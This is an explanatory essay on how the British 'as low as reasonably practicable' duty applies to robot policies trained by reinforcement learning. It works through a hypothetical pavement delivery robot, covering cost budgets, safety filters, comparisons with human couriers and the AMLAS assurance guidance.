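# Deciding which risk reductions are reasonably practicable for a trained policy

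## The reasonably practicable test and the policies it is applied to

In Britain, whoever creates a risk through work must reduce it to as low as reasonably practicable, which engineers shorten to ALARP. The standard developed in mines, factories and power stations, and developers must now meet it with machines whose behaviour comes from training. Suppose a company's delivery robots make a million deliveries a year on city pavements. The company has set a limit of one collision with a person per 10,000 deliveries, and in testing the robots collide 0.8 times per 10,000, which is within the limit. An engineer expects that one more night of training would cut the rate to about 0.7. Must the company run the extra night?

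The answer depends on the resources the night would take and the harm it would prevent, so the limit alone cannot settle it. The rule for comparing those resources with that harm comes from a court case about a coal mine.

### Risk in one scale, sacrifice in the other

The case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. Joseph Edwards, a colliery timberman, was walking along an underground roadway when a mass of material fell from its side and killed him. The wall was hard fireclay with no timber or lining to support it, and a fossilised tree had left a slippery plane inside. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to avoid the breach, as the legal-advice charity CASCAIDr explains in *Edwards v National Coal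 Board* (2017).

Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". For that proof, he said, the owner has to weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice of money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if the two are grossly disproportionate, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less the expense should count.

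The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator for most British workplaces, still builds on those sentences. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, gives an example at each extreme. Spending £1m to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. Between these extremes, the duty-holder (the person or organisation with the legal duty) should adopt the measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk the measure removes. Statutes mostly use the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), but HSE applies the same test to SFAIRP and ALARP.

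Under HSE's guidelines for inspectors, sacrifice includes the purchase price, installation, operation, maintenance and any productivity the measure directly takes away, as when a new guard slows a machine. It excludes the duty-holder's ability to pay, so a struggling start-up and a rich multinational face the same test. Any benefit the duty-holder gains from the measure is subtracted from the total.

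For the robots, suppose the extra night of training costs £400 in computing and £2,600 in staff time for the tests that must follow, £3,000 in all. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 collisions per 10,000 deliveries means 70 collisions a year instead of 80. Nearly all are knocks and bruises, and the company values preventing one at £200, so the benefit is £2,000 a year. On one year's figures, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the extra night. But to refuse it under *Edwards*, the company has to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and a ratio of 1.5 is hard to call gross. If the robots will run on this training for two years, the benefit is £4,000, which exceeds the cost, and the company has no argument for refusing. It should therefore probably run the extra night. It is harder to say how high the ratio must be before the company may lawfully refuse, and HSE has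 no formula for it.

A judge in *Quantum v Baker* called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". A briefing by the law firm Burges Salmon, *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, connects this remark to a current reform proposal. In November 2025, a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended new legislation under which risk reductions would be judged by whether they are proportionate to the level of risk. Its report, the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), also recommends that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. Ministers accepted all 47 recommendations in principle in March 2026, according to *Building our nuclear nation* (Minhinick, 2026). However, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that an assessment at the end of September found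 significant progress on only ten, with clarifications of risk definitions among the overdue items. It makes sense to apply the gross disproportion test for now, while expecting that a looser test may replace it.

### Three regions of risk

How much attention a risk deserves depends partly on its size. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the regulator HSE divides risks into three regions and suggests boundaries between them based on a person's yearly chance of dying.

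| Region | Worker | Member of the public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must change or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable if ALARP | between the two boundaries | between the two boundaries | People accept the risk for its benefits, provided the duty-holder keeps it ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in 1,000,000 | below 1 in 1,000,000 | The regulator does not usually press for more |

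HSE intended these as guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks. Risks rarely reach the upper limits; in British construction, for example, the death rate in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438. Although the framework is old, HSE says its principles are unaltered and still in use, as an account of the regulator's own decisions rather than as guidance for duty-holders. HSE has been reviewing its separate ALARP guidelines for inspectors since at least June 2025.

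The risk from the robots belongs in the bottom row. Suppose one collision in 20,000 is fatal. Eighty collisions a year would then cause an expected 0.004 deaths, which in a city of 100,000 people is a yearly risk of 1 in 25 million per resident. HSE prefers to assess the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the most exposed one. Someone who lives beside the depot and meets robots twenty times as often as the average resident faces a yearly risk of 1 in 1.25 million, which is still in the bottom row.

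The legal duty still applies in the lowest region. HSE's 2001 document notes that duty-holders must reduce even these risks wherever that is reasonably practicable. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the October 2025 guide for inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which enforces the same duty at nuclear sites, states more bluntly that the duty is separate from tolerability and applies whatever the size of the risk. A broadly acceptable risk may therefore not yet be ALARP, and a risk can remain unacceptable after the duty-holder has done everything reasonably practicable. An inspector will probably never visit the robot company, but after an injury a court could still want evidence of what other measures the company considered and why it didn't take them.

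### Good practice first, then "what more?"

HSE expects the duty-holder to begin with relevant good practice, meaning the standards of risk control that HSE recognises as satisfying the law in that kind of case. If a recognised standard covers the risk, following it properly is usually enough to show that the risk is ALARP, so most ALARP decisions involve no arithmetic. A duty-holder who prefers another method has to show that it controls the risk at least as well.

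New technology often lacks such a standard, or has one that covers only part of the risk. HSE then expects the duty-holder to follow whatever good practice exists, and then to consider whether anything more would reduce the risk. ONR summarises this second step as two questions: what more could the duty-holder do, and why shouldn't it do it? If several measures remain that the duty-holder has no good reason to reject, it must take the one, or the combination, that leaves the least risk. HSE will not accept a much lower cost as a reason for choosing a less protective option.

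The reasons can be qualitative, and ONR thinks they mainly should be. It considers cost-benefit analysis useful support for an ALARP argument but not enough on its own. The ratio of 1.5 for the extra night of training is therefore one piece of evidence. The company would also have to explain why it trusts the engineer's forecast and what else it could have done with the £3,000.

The reasonably practicable test suits a guard rail well. A loading bay either has a rail along its edge or doesn't. The duty-holder gets a price from an installer, estimates how many falls the rail would prevent, and compares the two once. After the rail is installed, the decision needs no review until something changes.

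A delivery robot that keeps 50 centimetres from pedestrians bumps into some of them. Increasing the distance to 60 centimetres reduces the collisions but makes each delivery take a little longer, as does increasing it to 61. Each of these distances is a further measure in the sense of *Edwards*, and each takes very little effort to try in simulation. ONR expects duty-holders to consider partial options and combinations of options, but it assumes a manageable list.

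### What a trained policy optimises

A trained policy is a learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The robot's policy turns camera images and position into speed and steering. Developers commonly train policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in simulation first, and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The reward is a number that scores performance on the task, such as one point for each parcel that arrives on time. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, here a single delivery.

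Reward for punctual parcels gives the program little reason to avoid people's ankles, so developers often keep a second tally. The safety cost is a number that training or testing assigns to unsafe events or states. It might be 1 for every collision, or the seconds that a robot spends within half a metre of someone. The developer then fixes a cost budget, *d*, the most expected safety cost per episode that the policy is allowed, and training looks for the policy that earns the most reward within it:

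$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, *r* and *c* are the reward and safety cost at each time step *t*, and 𝔼 is the average over many episodes. If each collision counts as 1, the robot company's limit is *d* = 0.0001.

Safety cost appears only in the constraint, so reducing it further below *d* does not in itself increase the quantity that training maximises. Suppose policy A collides once per 10,000 deliveries and delivers 98.0% of parcels on time, while policy B collides half as often and delivers 97.9% on time. Both meet the budget, and the formula selects A. Over a million deliveries, B would prevent 50 collisions, worth £10,000 at £200 each, but make 1,000 more parcels late. If a late parcel loses the company £5, the sacrifice is £5,000. This is half the benefit and far from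 grossly disproportionate, so the company ought to deploy B.

Evidence that a policy meets its budget therefore does not establish that its risk has been reduced ALARP. British regulators have long made the same distinction. Under the hazardous-substance rules that HSE described in 2001, some chemicals had a maximum exposure limit, and employers had to keep exposure under that limit and as far below it as was reasonably practicable. ONR holds that a new nuclear facility can meet all of the regulator's numerical safety levels and still not be ALARP. A cost budget works best as a similar upper limit, used to reject policies that are plainly too dangerous before looking for further risk reductions in those that meet it.

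### Four settings that always have a next step

Most further risk reductions for a trained policy are continuous mitigations, which are measures the developer can adopt in any amount. Four of them matter most.

One way to reduce risk is to train the policy further, as in the opening example. The sacrifice is the extra computing, delay and fresh testing, and the gain usually shrinks as training goes on.

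A safety filter is a separate component that checks each output the policy proposes and blocks or replaces it when it looks unsafe. Its strictness is adjustable. For example, it might halt a robot when the estimated chance of contact in the next two seconds exceeds 5%, 2% or 1%. Lower thresholds catch more real dangers but also cause more unnecessary stops.

The developer can also tighten the budget, for instance by cutting *d* from 1 collision per 10,000 deliveries to 0.9 and training again. Retraining then has to produce a policy that meets the tighter budget, typically by giving up some reward. The fourth setting is the safety margin, which is the extra distance, time or threshold kept beyond the point at which harm is expected. On a narrow pavement, increasing the margin from 50 to 60 centimetres may leave the robot waiting behind a pushchair for a whole street.

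Late parcels and needless halts count as sacrifice, as the slower machine does in HSE's example of the new guard. A robot that gives pedestrians more room may also swerve into the path of cyclists. HSE's guidelines treat a risk transferred in this way as a reduction in the measure's benefit rather than as sacrifice, provided it arises from the same hazard.

Applying *Edwards* to settings like these raises two difficulties. One is that the settings have no natural stopping point. After the extra night of training, the company could always add another. Suppose each night prevents half as many collisions as the one before and costs the same £3,000. On one year's benefit, the ratio of sacrifice to benefit is 1.5 for the first night, then 3, 6 and 12. At some point the sacrifice becomes grossly disproportionate, but nothing in the training process identifies that point, and the company could equally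 have trained in half-nights or weeks. Training until improvement stops would not resolve the difficulty, since ALARP has never required that. HSE lists the idea that regulators can insist on every possible control as a fallacy about the test.

There is also little settled practice to start from. For a guard rail, somebody has already worked out what is normally enough. HSE says its approach to AI is still in development and that it is working with standards bodies on benchmarks for how AI interacts with machinery. ONR warns that in novel circumstances good practice is usually only a starting point for a more detailed demonstration. A company choosing how strict to make the filter on a pavement robot has to work out even that starting point itself.

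## Finding a baseline when no good practice is established

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), a guide for inspectors, lists the conditions a practice must meet for HSE to recognise it as good practice. The practice needs a clear scope, so that people can tell which circumstances it covers, and a clear specification, either in writing or as a well-defined habit adopted across an industry. Whoever formulated it must have considered the risk to individuals and to society, the sacrifice and benefits, and whether the controls are feasible and how well they work. It should also rely as much as possible on removing the hazard or controlling it at source with physical engineering, and as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment.

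A speed limiter in a delivery robot's motor controller meets the last condition well. Lowering the limit from 6 km/h to 4 km/h cuts a 40 kg robot's kinetic energy at top speed from about 56 joules to about 25, which makes collisions at that speed gentler whatever the policy does. Telling a remote operator to watch the screen near schools is a procedure that fails whenever the operator looks away.

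Approved Codes of Practice have a special legal status. If a company is prosecuted and has ignored a relevant part of one, the court will find the company at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way. HSE also recognises its own guidance as good practice, and may recognise published standards and guidance from other government departments and trade bodies.

Good practice differs from best practice, which in HSE's usage normally means a standard above the legal minimum. If the best performer set the minimum, one company buying a better sensor would put every other company in breach of the law, however much the sensor cost, and the test would no longer take sacrifice into account. HSE still expects a new installation to create no more risk than "the best of existing practice for comparable functions", according to its design guidance, *Policy and guidance on reducing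 risks as low as reasonably practicable*. Inspectors may also ask whether a higher standard that some companies already achieve has become good practice for the rest.

A practice does not qualify as good practice just because it is common. Suppose five operators of pavement robots all keep 40 cm from pedestrians because they all began with the same simulator's default setting. The practice is clear and universal, but nobody has compared the collisions at 40 cm with those at 50 cm, or assessed the money, time and trouble the extra 10 cm would take. HSE can recognise an unwritten practice, but only if it meets the same conditions as a written one.

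### Standards, software practice, benchmarks and competitors

Process standards for machine learning are an obvious place to start. The safety consultancy Adelard lists several in its report for ONR, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). They include ISO/IEC 5469 on functional safety and AI, and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. Guidance such as AMLAS, a method for assuring machine-learned components, belongs in the same group. These documents easily meet HSE's conditions on scope and specification.

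Process standards are much less help with the size of a budget. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen write that the main automotive safety standards leave the choice of technology open and require developers to analyse hazards and risks and to mitigate them. A robot company could do all of that with a budget of one collision per 1,000 deliveries or one per 10,000, and the paperwork might look much the same. A process standard can therefore be good practice for how to work, for example by testing the policy on data that played no part in its training, while giving no number for *d*. A company that follows one has better evidence about its risk, but still has to justify the level of risk it accepts.

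Established practice for conventional control software has the opposite problem. It is mature but was written for a different kind of system. Engineers normally begin with a specification and trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Adelard finds that current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour and reach decisions opaquely, which makes hazard analysis very difficult and limits what testing can achieve. A policy that learned from rewards has no line of code for giving way to a pushchair, so an inspector cannot trace that requirement. Conventional software practice therefore fails the scope condition for the policy itself.

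Established practice still covers much of the robot. The emergency stop, the speed limiter and the battery controls are ordinary engineering, and so is the safety filter if engineers write it as ordinary code. Adelard recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component. The company can then apply established practice to most parts and look for a new baseline only for the policy. Adelard mostly assumes that the policy stops learning before deployment, because showing that every later change would be safe is probably infeasible in most cases. A baseline for a fixed policy would not apply to one that keeps learning on the street.

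Researchers also publish methods for training policies to stay within a limit on safety violations, called a cost budget, and compare them on benchmarks, which are sets of simulated tasks with fixed rules. Suppose a benchmark allows a simulated robot to spend 25 time steps of a 1,000-step episode in a forbidden zone. If the delivery company copied that budget, its robots could spend 2.5% of their time too close to people, or 30 seconds of a 20-minute delivery. A budget that makes algorithms easy to compare may not reflect the injuries people could suffer or the sacrifice needed to avoid them, and if it doesn't, it fails HSE's condition on risk and sacrifice. The methods are more useful, as evidence that a tighter budget is technically feasible.

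Other developers' practice comes closest to what HSE means by existing practice for comparable functions, but companies tend to publish results rather than settings. The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries. These figures don't include a filter threshold or safety margin that another company could adopt, and the department warns that they may not hold for other operators or for Britain.

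The robot company could learn from a rival's collision rate even without knowing the rival's settings. If the rival had 0.5 collisions per 10,000 deliveries on similar pavements, the company would need a good explanation for its own rate of 0.8. The comparison would be much less useful if the rival worked only on a university campus with wide paths.

### What British regulators now say about AI

HSE applies the existing duty to AI: employers must assess the risks and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. In its current statement on AI, which sets out work for 2026/27, HSE says that as benchmarks develop, it wants AI risk to become "no longer novel" and employers to manage it like any other risk. It plans new guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI, which it had not committed to in the December 2025 version. It has also reviewed important machinery standards and guidance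 to find ways to support the safe adoption of robotics and AI. However, the statement does not give an acceptable failure rate or name any AI standard as good practice.

ONR published its approach to AI in April 2024 and a joint paper with the Canadian and American nuclear regulators that September. Adelard's report, finalised in March 2026, is part of ONR's work on how nuclear regulation could safely allow AI. It describes the regulatory landscape as still emerging, even though several standards had appeared in the previous year, and proposes further research before wide adoption. These are a consultant's findings, not ONR policy, but they give a company little reason to expect an established baseline soon.

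Where good practice is missing or disputed, HSE's design guidance tells inspectors to apply good design principles, such as removing hazards before controlling them. For hazards that could harm many people at once, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that failure is improbable. Such hazards could arise from a policy controlling a chemical plant, but not from one controlling a pavement robot.

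### Comparison with the people the policy replaces

The remaining candidate is the performance of whoever did the job before. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?* (Koopman, 2023) lists a French version, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. In automated driving, the idea is usually called positive risk balance, which requires an automated system to cause less harm than the human performance it replaces. Some writers also accept equal harm. Koopman and Widen trace much of the idea to an ethics commission of the German transport ministry, which concluded in 2017 that licensing automated vehicles was unjustifiable unless it promised at least some reduction in harm compared with human driving.

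The result depends heavily on which humans the robots are compared with. In a review that ended in 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission put forward three possible standards for automated vehicles, which can also be applied to the robots. Suppose human couriers used to make the deliveries by bicycle, and the average courier hit someone 2.0 times per 10,000 deliveries. Careful and competent couriers hit someone 1.2 times per 10,000. Of those 1.2 collisions, the courier was at fault in 0.7, and a pedestrian stepped out without looking in the other 0.5.

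| Candidate standard | Human collisions per 10,000 deliveries | Robots at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, safer than the average human driver | 2.0 | Pass |
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | 1.2 | Pass |
| As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident | 0.5 | Fail |

Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about anything more specific. The Commissions therefore recommended that the law require the Secretary of State for Transport to publish a standard.

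The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain should be better than it would be without them. A fleet could achieve the first aim and miss the second. Suppose delivery robots make a million deliveries a year, of which 400,000 replace couriers' trips and the rest replace errands that customers used to run on foot without causing collisions. Careful couriers would have caused 48 collisions on the trips that were replaced, and the robots cause 80 in total. Each robot delivery is safer than a courier's, but there are 32 more collisions a year.

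In June 2026 the Department for Transport proposed setting the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, rather than higher. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that one could add to the demands of a forthcoming United Nations regulation and delay the safety benefits of deployment. Opinion was divided, and according to the department's summary of responses to its 2025 call for evidence, a number of respondents thought careful and competent driving was too low a standard because machines do not get distracted and may detect objects better.

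The draft contains ten principles about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and keeping safe margins in bad weather, but no numerical target. The department's reasons for omitting one apply to many trained policies. Early deployments are too small to give statistically significant results, risk varies by type of road, and collision figures become available only after the decision to authorise. The robot company would have the same problem with a short trial. In 50,000 deliveries, careful couriers would have about six collisions and the robots about four, and chance could easily produce that difference.

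These principles are still in draft, so for now they are better evidence of the government's thinking than of settled good practice. According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, still described the statement as a draft two days after MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November. In Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2025), a minister put full implementation of the Act in the second half of 2027.

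### Objections to the human comparison

Koopman and Widen accept positive risk balance as a necessary condition but argue that it is far from sufficient, partly for practical reasons. A new robotaxi in fair weather on empty city streets will compare well with an average that includes old cars, snow and drunk drivers. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five. Deaths are also too rare to compare early on. The paper gives a rate of about one per 192 million miles in the UK, when robotaxi companies were each claiming perhaps one to three million miles. At an expected 0.004 deaths a year, the delivery robots would take about 250 years to cause one death.

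Koopman and Widen also describe a *risk subsidy*, in which one safety feature hides the harm done by another part of the system. In their example, automated vehicles have 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking. The computer driver is worse than a human driving the same vehicle. They cite an analysis in which early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off. The same could be true of the robots. Suppose they have an automatic brake that the couriers' bicycles lacked, and would have 0.6 collisions per 10,000 deliveries if a person steered them remotely. Their rate of 0.8 under the policy is lower than the couriers' 1.2, but 0.2 higher than it would be under human control.

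Koopman and Widen also raise the objection of *risk transfer*, where total harm falls but some group suffers more. If collisions fell from 120 to 80 a year while those involving people with white canes rose from 4 to 12, the total would hide a serious problem. They expect the public to reject such an outcome, especially if the group is already vulnerable. Under the department's draft principles, vehicles would similarly have to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. In its design guidance, HSE asks duty-holders to consider the balance of risk between workers and the public, which matters when a robot reduces the risk to couriers but increases it for pedestrians.

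The objection most relevant to ALARP concerns avoidable patterns of loss. Koopman and Widen imagine automated vehicles that halve total deaths, but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They predict that people will object to systematic losses that a developer could have prevented at reasonable cost, even when the total has fallen. Suppose 20 of the robots' 80 collisions happen as they emerge from behind bus shelters. Slowing down at mapped shelters would prevent 15 of these, worth £3,000 a year at £200 each, and cost £1,000 in engineering and late parcels. The company should make this change regardless of the couriers' record.

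Several respondents to the department's call for evidence said that it was difficult or wrong to compare people and machines directly. Some proposed judging vehicles before deployment by whether their developers had followed good design, testing and engineering practice, and comparing them with humans only as data accumulated. This would avoid a misleading early comparison, but it has the same gap as a process standard, because a developer could follow all of this practice and still choose a very generous budget. Ruling that out requires a comparator, and human performance is often the only one with supporting data.

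In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman keeps positive risk balance as one of several thresholds. Others include no substantive increase in risk to an identifiable group, and avoiding crashes about as well as a competent commercial driver. A vehicle has to pass them all, so a good score on one cannot make up for failing another. This avoids many of the problems with using a single total.

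### Why beating a human is not enough

Once the vehicle is no worse than human drivers on average, Koopman considers it good enough on that measure and treats further improvement as optional. ALARP still requires a further improvement unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate.

The extra night of training has a ratio of sacrifice to benefit of 1.5 on one year's figures. If careful couriers had collided 5 times per 10,000 deliveries instead of 1.2, the robots would look far better by comparison, but the ratio would still be 1.5. HSE's guide for inspectors says the calculation should start from the current situation. The company therefore starts from its own 80 collisions. It cannot use the 40 it has already avoided relative to careful couriers to offset the ten a year that the extra night would prevent.

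The one way human performance can enter the calculation is through delay. Koopman and Widen report that some advocates of automated vehicles treat any measurable fall in deaths as a reason to deploy sooner. Suppose the robots have not yet launched, and the extra training and tests would delay them by a week. Careful couriers would make about 19,000 deliveries in that week and have roughly 0.8 more collisions than the robots would. That harm counts against the measure, but it is small compared with ten fewer collisions in the first year. A much longer delay or a much smaller improvement could change the answer.

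The German commission's rules leave the same question open. As Koopman and Widen summarise them, residual risks can be acceptable under a positive risk balance if they are *technologically unavoidable*. It is hard to call a risk unavoidable if the developer could remove it with one more night of training.

### An order of search, and what to record

A company without an obvious baseline can search in this order:

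1. Divide the system into parts. For brakes, batteries, emergency stops and conventional code, look for Approved Codes of Practice, HSE guidance and published standards, and follow whatever applies.
2. Choose a process standard whose scope covers the trained policy, and follow it. Note separately any budget, margin or threshold that it leaves open.
3. Find the lowest risk that anyone has achieved in a comparable function, including other developers. Ask how they achieved it as well as what they achieved.
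4. Measure the people or system being replaced. Use careful and competent people in the same places, with the same safety equipment if possible, and break the results down by group.
5. Use the lowest comparable risk level as an upper limit, unless the company's own limit is already stricter. If nothing is comparable, set a provisional limit using good design principles.

Published training methods fit better in the later list of possible improvements than in this search.

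The baseline for the robots, taken from careful couriers, is 1.2 collisions per 10,000 deliveries. The company's existing limit of 1.0 is stricter, so the company should keep it. The policy meets that limit with a rate of 0.8, and the search for further reductions starts from that rate. If the company has never tested a remote human driver on the same robots, it should record that it cannot rule out a risk subsidy.

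HSE notes that there is no explicit general duty to record every option considered, but finds it hard to see how a duty-holder could demonstrate ALARP without referring to the ones it discarded. The same reasoning applies to a failed search for a baseline. "No standard exists" is a weak record, because an inspector cannot tell whether anyone looked. A useful entry gives the date, the sources, the reason for rejecting each candidate, the provisional choice and the event that will reopen the question. For the distance from pedestrians, it might read:

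> On 30 November 2026 we searched HSE codes and guidance, the ISO and BSI catalogues, two trade bodies, and five operators' published reports. No recognised standard gives a distance for pavement robots. All five operators use 40 cm, but none gives injury data or explains the choice, so we do not treat it as good practice. We have provisionally set the distance at 50 cm and limited speed to 4 km/h. We have not yet shown that 50 cm is ALARP, so we will consider larger distances in the option appraisal. We will search again when HSE publishes its AI guidance, after any injury, or by June 2027.

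## What AMLAS, SACE and UL 4600 say about how much is enough

The robot company now has a limit of 1.0 collisions per 10,000 deliveries and a policy with a rate of 0.8, but no established distance to keep from pedestrians. It still needs a process standard that covers the trained policy. There are four obvious candidates. Three come from the University of York: AMLAS for machine-learned components, AMLAS-RL for components trained by reinforcement learning, and SACE for the autonomous system as a whole. The fourth is UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. A developer who follows any of them builds a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

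Following AMLAS, SACE and UL 4600 would greatly improve the company's evidence about its risk, but it would not settle whether to run the extra night of training. Under each of them, the developer has to get a definition of acceptable risk from elsewhere, and the argument is complete once the evidence shows that the system meets that definition.

### AMLAS starts from somebody else's risk target

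Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Scoping: the developer describes the system, its surroundings and the component's role, and decides which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet.
2. Requirements: engineers translate those requirements into quantities they can measure on a model, covering both its normal performance and its robustness to changes such as rain or a dirty lens.
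3. Data: the team gathers separate sets for development, internal testing and verification, and checks that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Learning: developers train candidate models, try them on the internal test data and select one.
5. Verification: people who are independent of the developers test the selected model on data the developers have never seen, looking for realistic ways to make it fail.
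6. Deployment: engineers install the model in the real system, test it there, and plan for the errors it will still make.

Each stage of AMLAS ends with a written argument, and a bad result at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, but it says parts of the method should also help with reinforcement learning.

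The acceptable level of risk is set before the first stage of AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues call the system-level safety requirements, including acceptable risk targets, a fundamental input, and expect them to come from domain experts or regulations. They suggest drawing the criterion from an existing system whose performance the new one should match or beat, existing standards for safety-critical systems, or the views of stakeholders who understand the setting. The robot company looked in much the same places for its baseline. The AMLAS argument explicitly assumes that the system safety process has identified the right requirements, and evidence for that assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system.

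*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a later journal article, shows how to turn a safety target for a car into requirements for the model that detects stop signs. It suggests that the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles could be set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing that number by the number of signs the car will meet over the same distance gives an acceptable chance of missing any one of them. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the detector can fail in some. After allowing for braking distance, the article requires the model to detect a sign correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. False detections must stay below 1% per frame, because a car that brakes for an imaginary sign may be hit from behind.

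The same steps work for the robots. If each delivery involves 40 encounters with pedestrians, 10,000 deliveries involve 400,000 encounters. The limit of 1.0 collision per 10,000 deliveries then allows one collision per 400,000 encounters. If a conventional emergency brake prevents half of the collisions the policy would otherwise cause, the policy itself may fail once per 200,000 encounters. AMLAS explicitly allows this kind of credit for protection elsewhere in the system.

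Every figure in that calculation comes from the limit of 1.0, so a limit of 2.0 would have doubled the failures allowed. The translation is still valuable because it requires somebody to choose a number. A human courier decides in the moment how close is too close. Hawkins and colleagues point out that society has often left such judgements to an accountable person, and that developers of a learned component have to settle them at the design stage, in discussion with domain experts.

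### Choosing among models that already pass

AMLAS comes closest to the ALARP question in its fourth stage, when the team picks one model from several. The team must select the model that best meets the requirements, which may conflict. AMLAS describes this as a choice on a Pareto front, the set of options where none can be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. In its example, five models classify objects into ten types. All five exceed the minimum accuracy for every type, but each is better than the others at one particular type. The developer therefore has to decide which type matters most, and the answer may differ between town and country.

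Suppose the robot company has trained three policies, all within its limit:

| Policy | Collisions per 10,000 deliveries | Parcels on time |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 98.0% |
| Y | 0.5 | 97.8% |
| Z | 0.4 | 95.0% |

All three options are on the Pareto front, because each gain in safety makes more parcels late. Under AMLAS, the company could select X, record that its customers value punctuality, and move on to verification.

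The British duty gives the company less freedom. Over a million deliveries, Y would prevent 30 more collisions than X, worth £6,000 at £200 each, but make 2,000 more parcels late, which loses £10,000 at £5 each. The sacrifice is about 1.7 times the benefit, so the company would struggle to call it grossly disproportionate and would need a much better reason than late parcels to refuse Y. Moving from Y to Z would prevent ten more collisions, worth £2,000, at a sacrifice of £140,000. That is 70 times the benefit, so the company could justify refusing Z.

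Selecting from the Pareto front, as in AMLAS, does in effect rule out turning down extra safety that would not reduce performance. If a fourth policy collided 0.9 times and delivered 97.5% on time, X would beat it on both, and the company could not sensibly choose it. But this only applies to models the team has already trained. If the team trained X, saw that it met the limit and stopped, Y would never be compared with it.

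In the journal article, developers also first collect the candidates that meet the safety requirements and then select the "optimal" one in light of the trade-offs. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that safety alone will not drive design decisions, because a component also has to perform well, be reusable and be interpretable. They require the developer to show that these other aims do not compromise the safety requirements. A company can show this for X because X meets the limit, so the extra 30 collisions a year do not count as a compromise.

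AMLAS also includes an example of a setting that a developer can adjust by any amount, although it does not treat the choice as a question of reasonable practicability. A system for diagnosing eye disease sorts patients into four groups, from urgent referral to observation. Lowering the threshold for an urgent referral catches more of the people who need one, but sends more people to hospital unnecessarily. The developer plots both rates at different thresholds and marks the point where the balance is acceptable. The example then compares the system with eight specialists. At one setting, the system labels 13 urgent cases as routine, while one of the specialists labels 20 that way.

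A pavement robot's safety filter has this kind of threshold. Plotting the whole curve is a good way to begin, because it shows how many more unnecessary stops each further reduction in missed dangers would cause. Choosing a point on the curve still requires a reason. "Balanced performance" could describe a filter that halts the robot at a 2% chance of contact or one that halts it at 1%, and showing that the filter outperforms a specialist or a courier would not decide between them.

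AMLAS's notes on model learning also tell developers to consider trade-offs between hardware cost and performance, and between performance and robustness, but give no rule for how much performance a developer may give up to save on hardware. AMLAS comes closest to the language of the British duty in a note about data. Film of a young child crossing in front of a fast car would be useful, but gathering it "is not practicable", so developers may work with an imperfect data set if they provide a clear rationale. That rationale explains why something is missing, but doesn't have to weigh the effort of filling the gap, perhaps with simulated children, against the risk of leaving it open.

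The guidance gives an example of a rule for stopping training that doesn't take risk into account. The developer stops once the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the right ones, has stayed within a small range for ten iterations. Engineers call this early stopping, and use it so that a model does not learn the quirks of its training data. It's a good rule for that purpose, but the loss is averaged over every moment of every delivery, so a collision that happens in one delivery out of 12,500 contributes very little to it. The loss could be flat while the collision rate was still falling. To justify stopping under ALARP, the company would need to estimate how many collisions more training would prevent, and what the training and testing would take.

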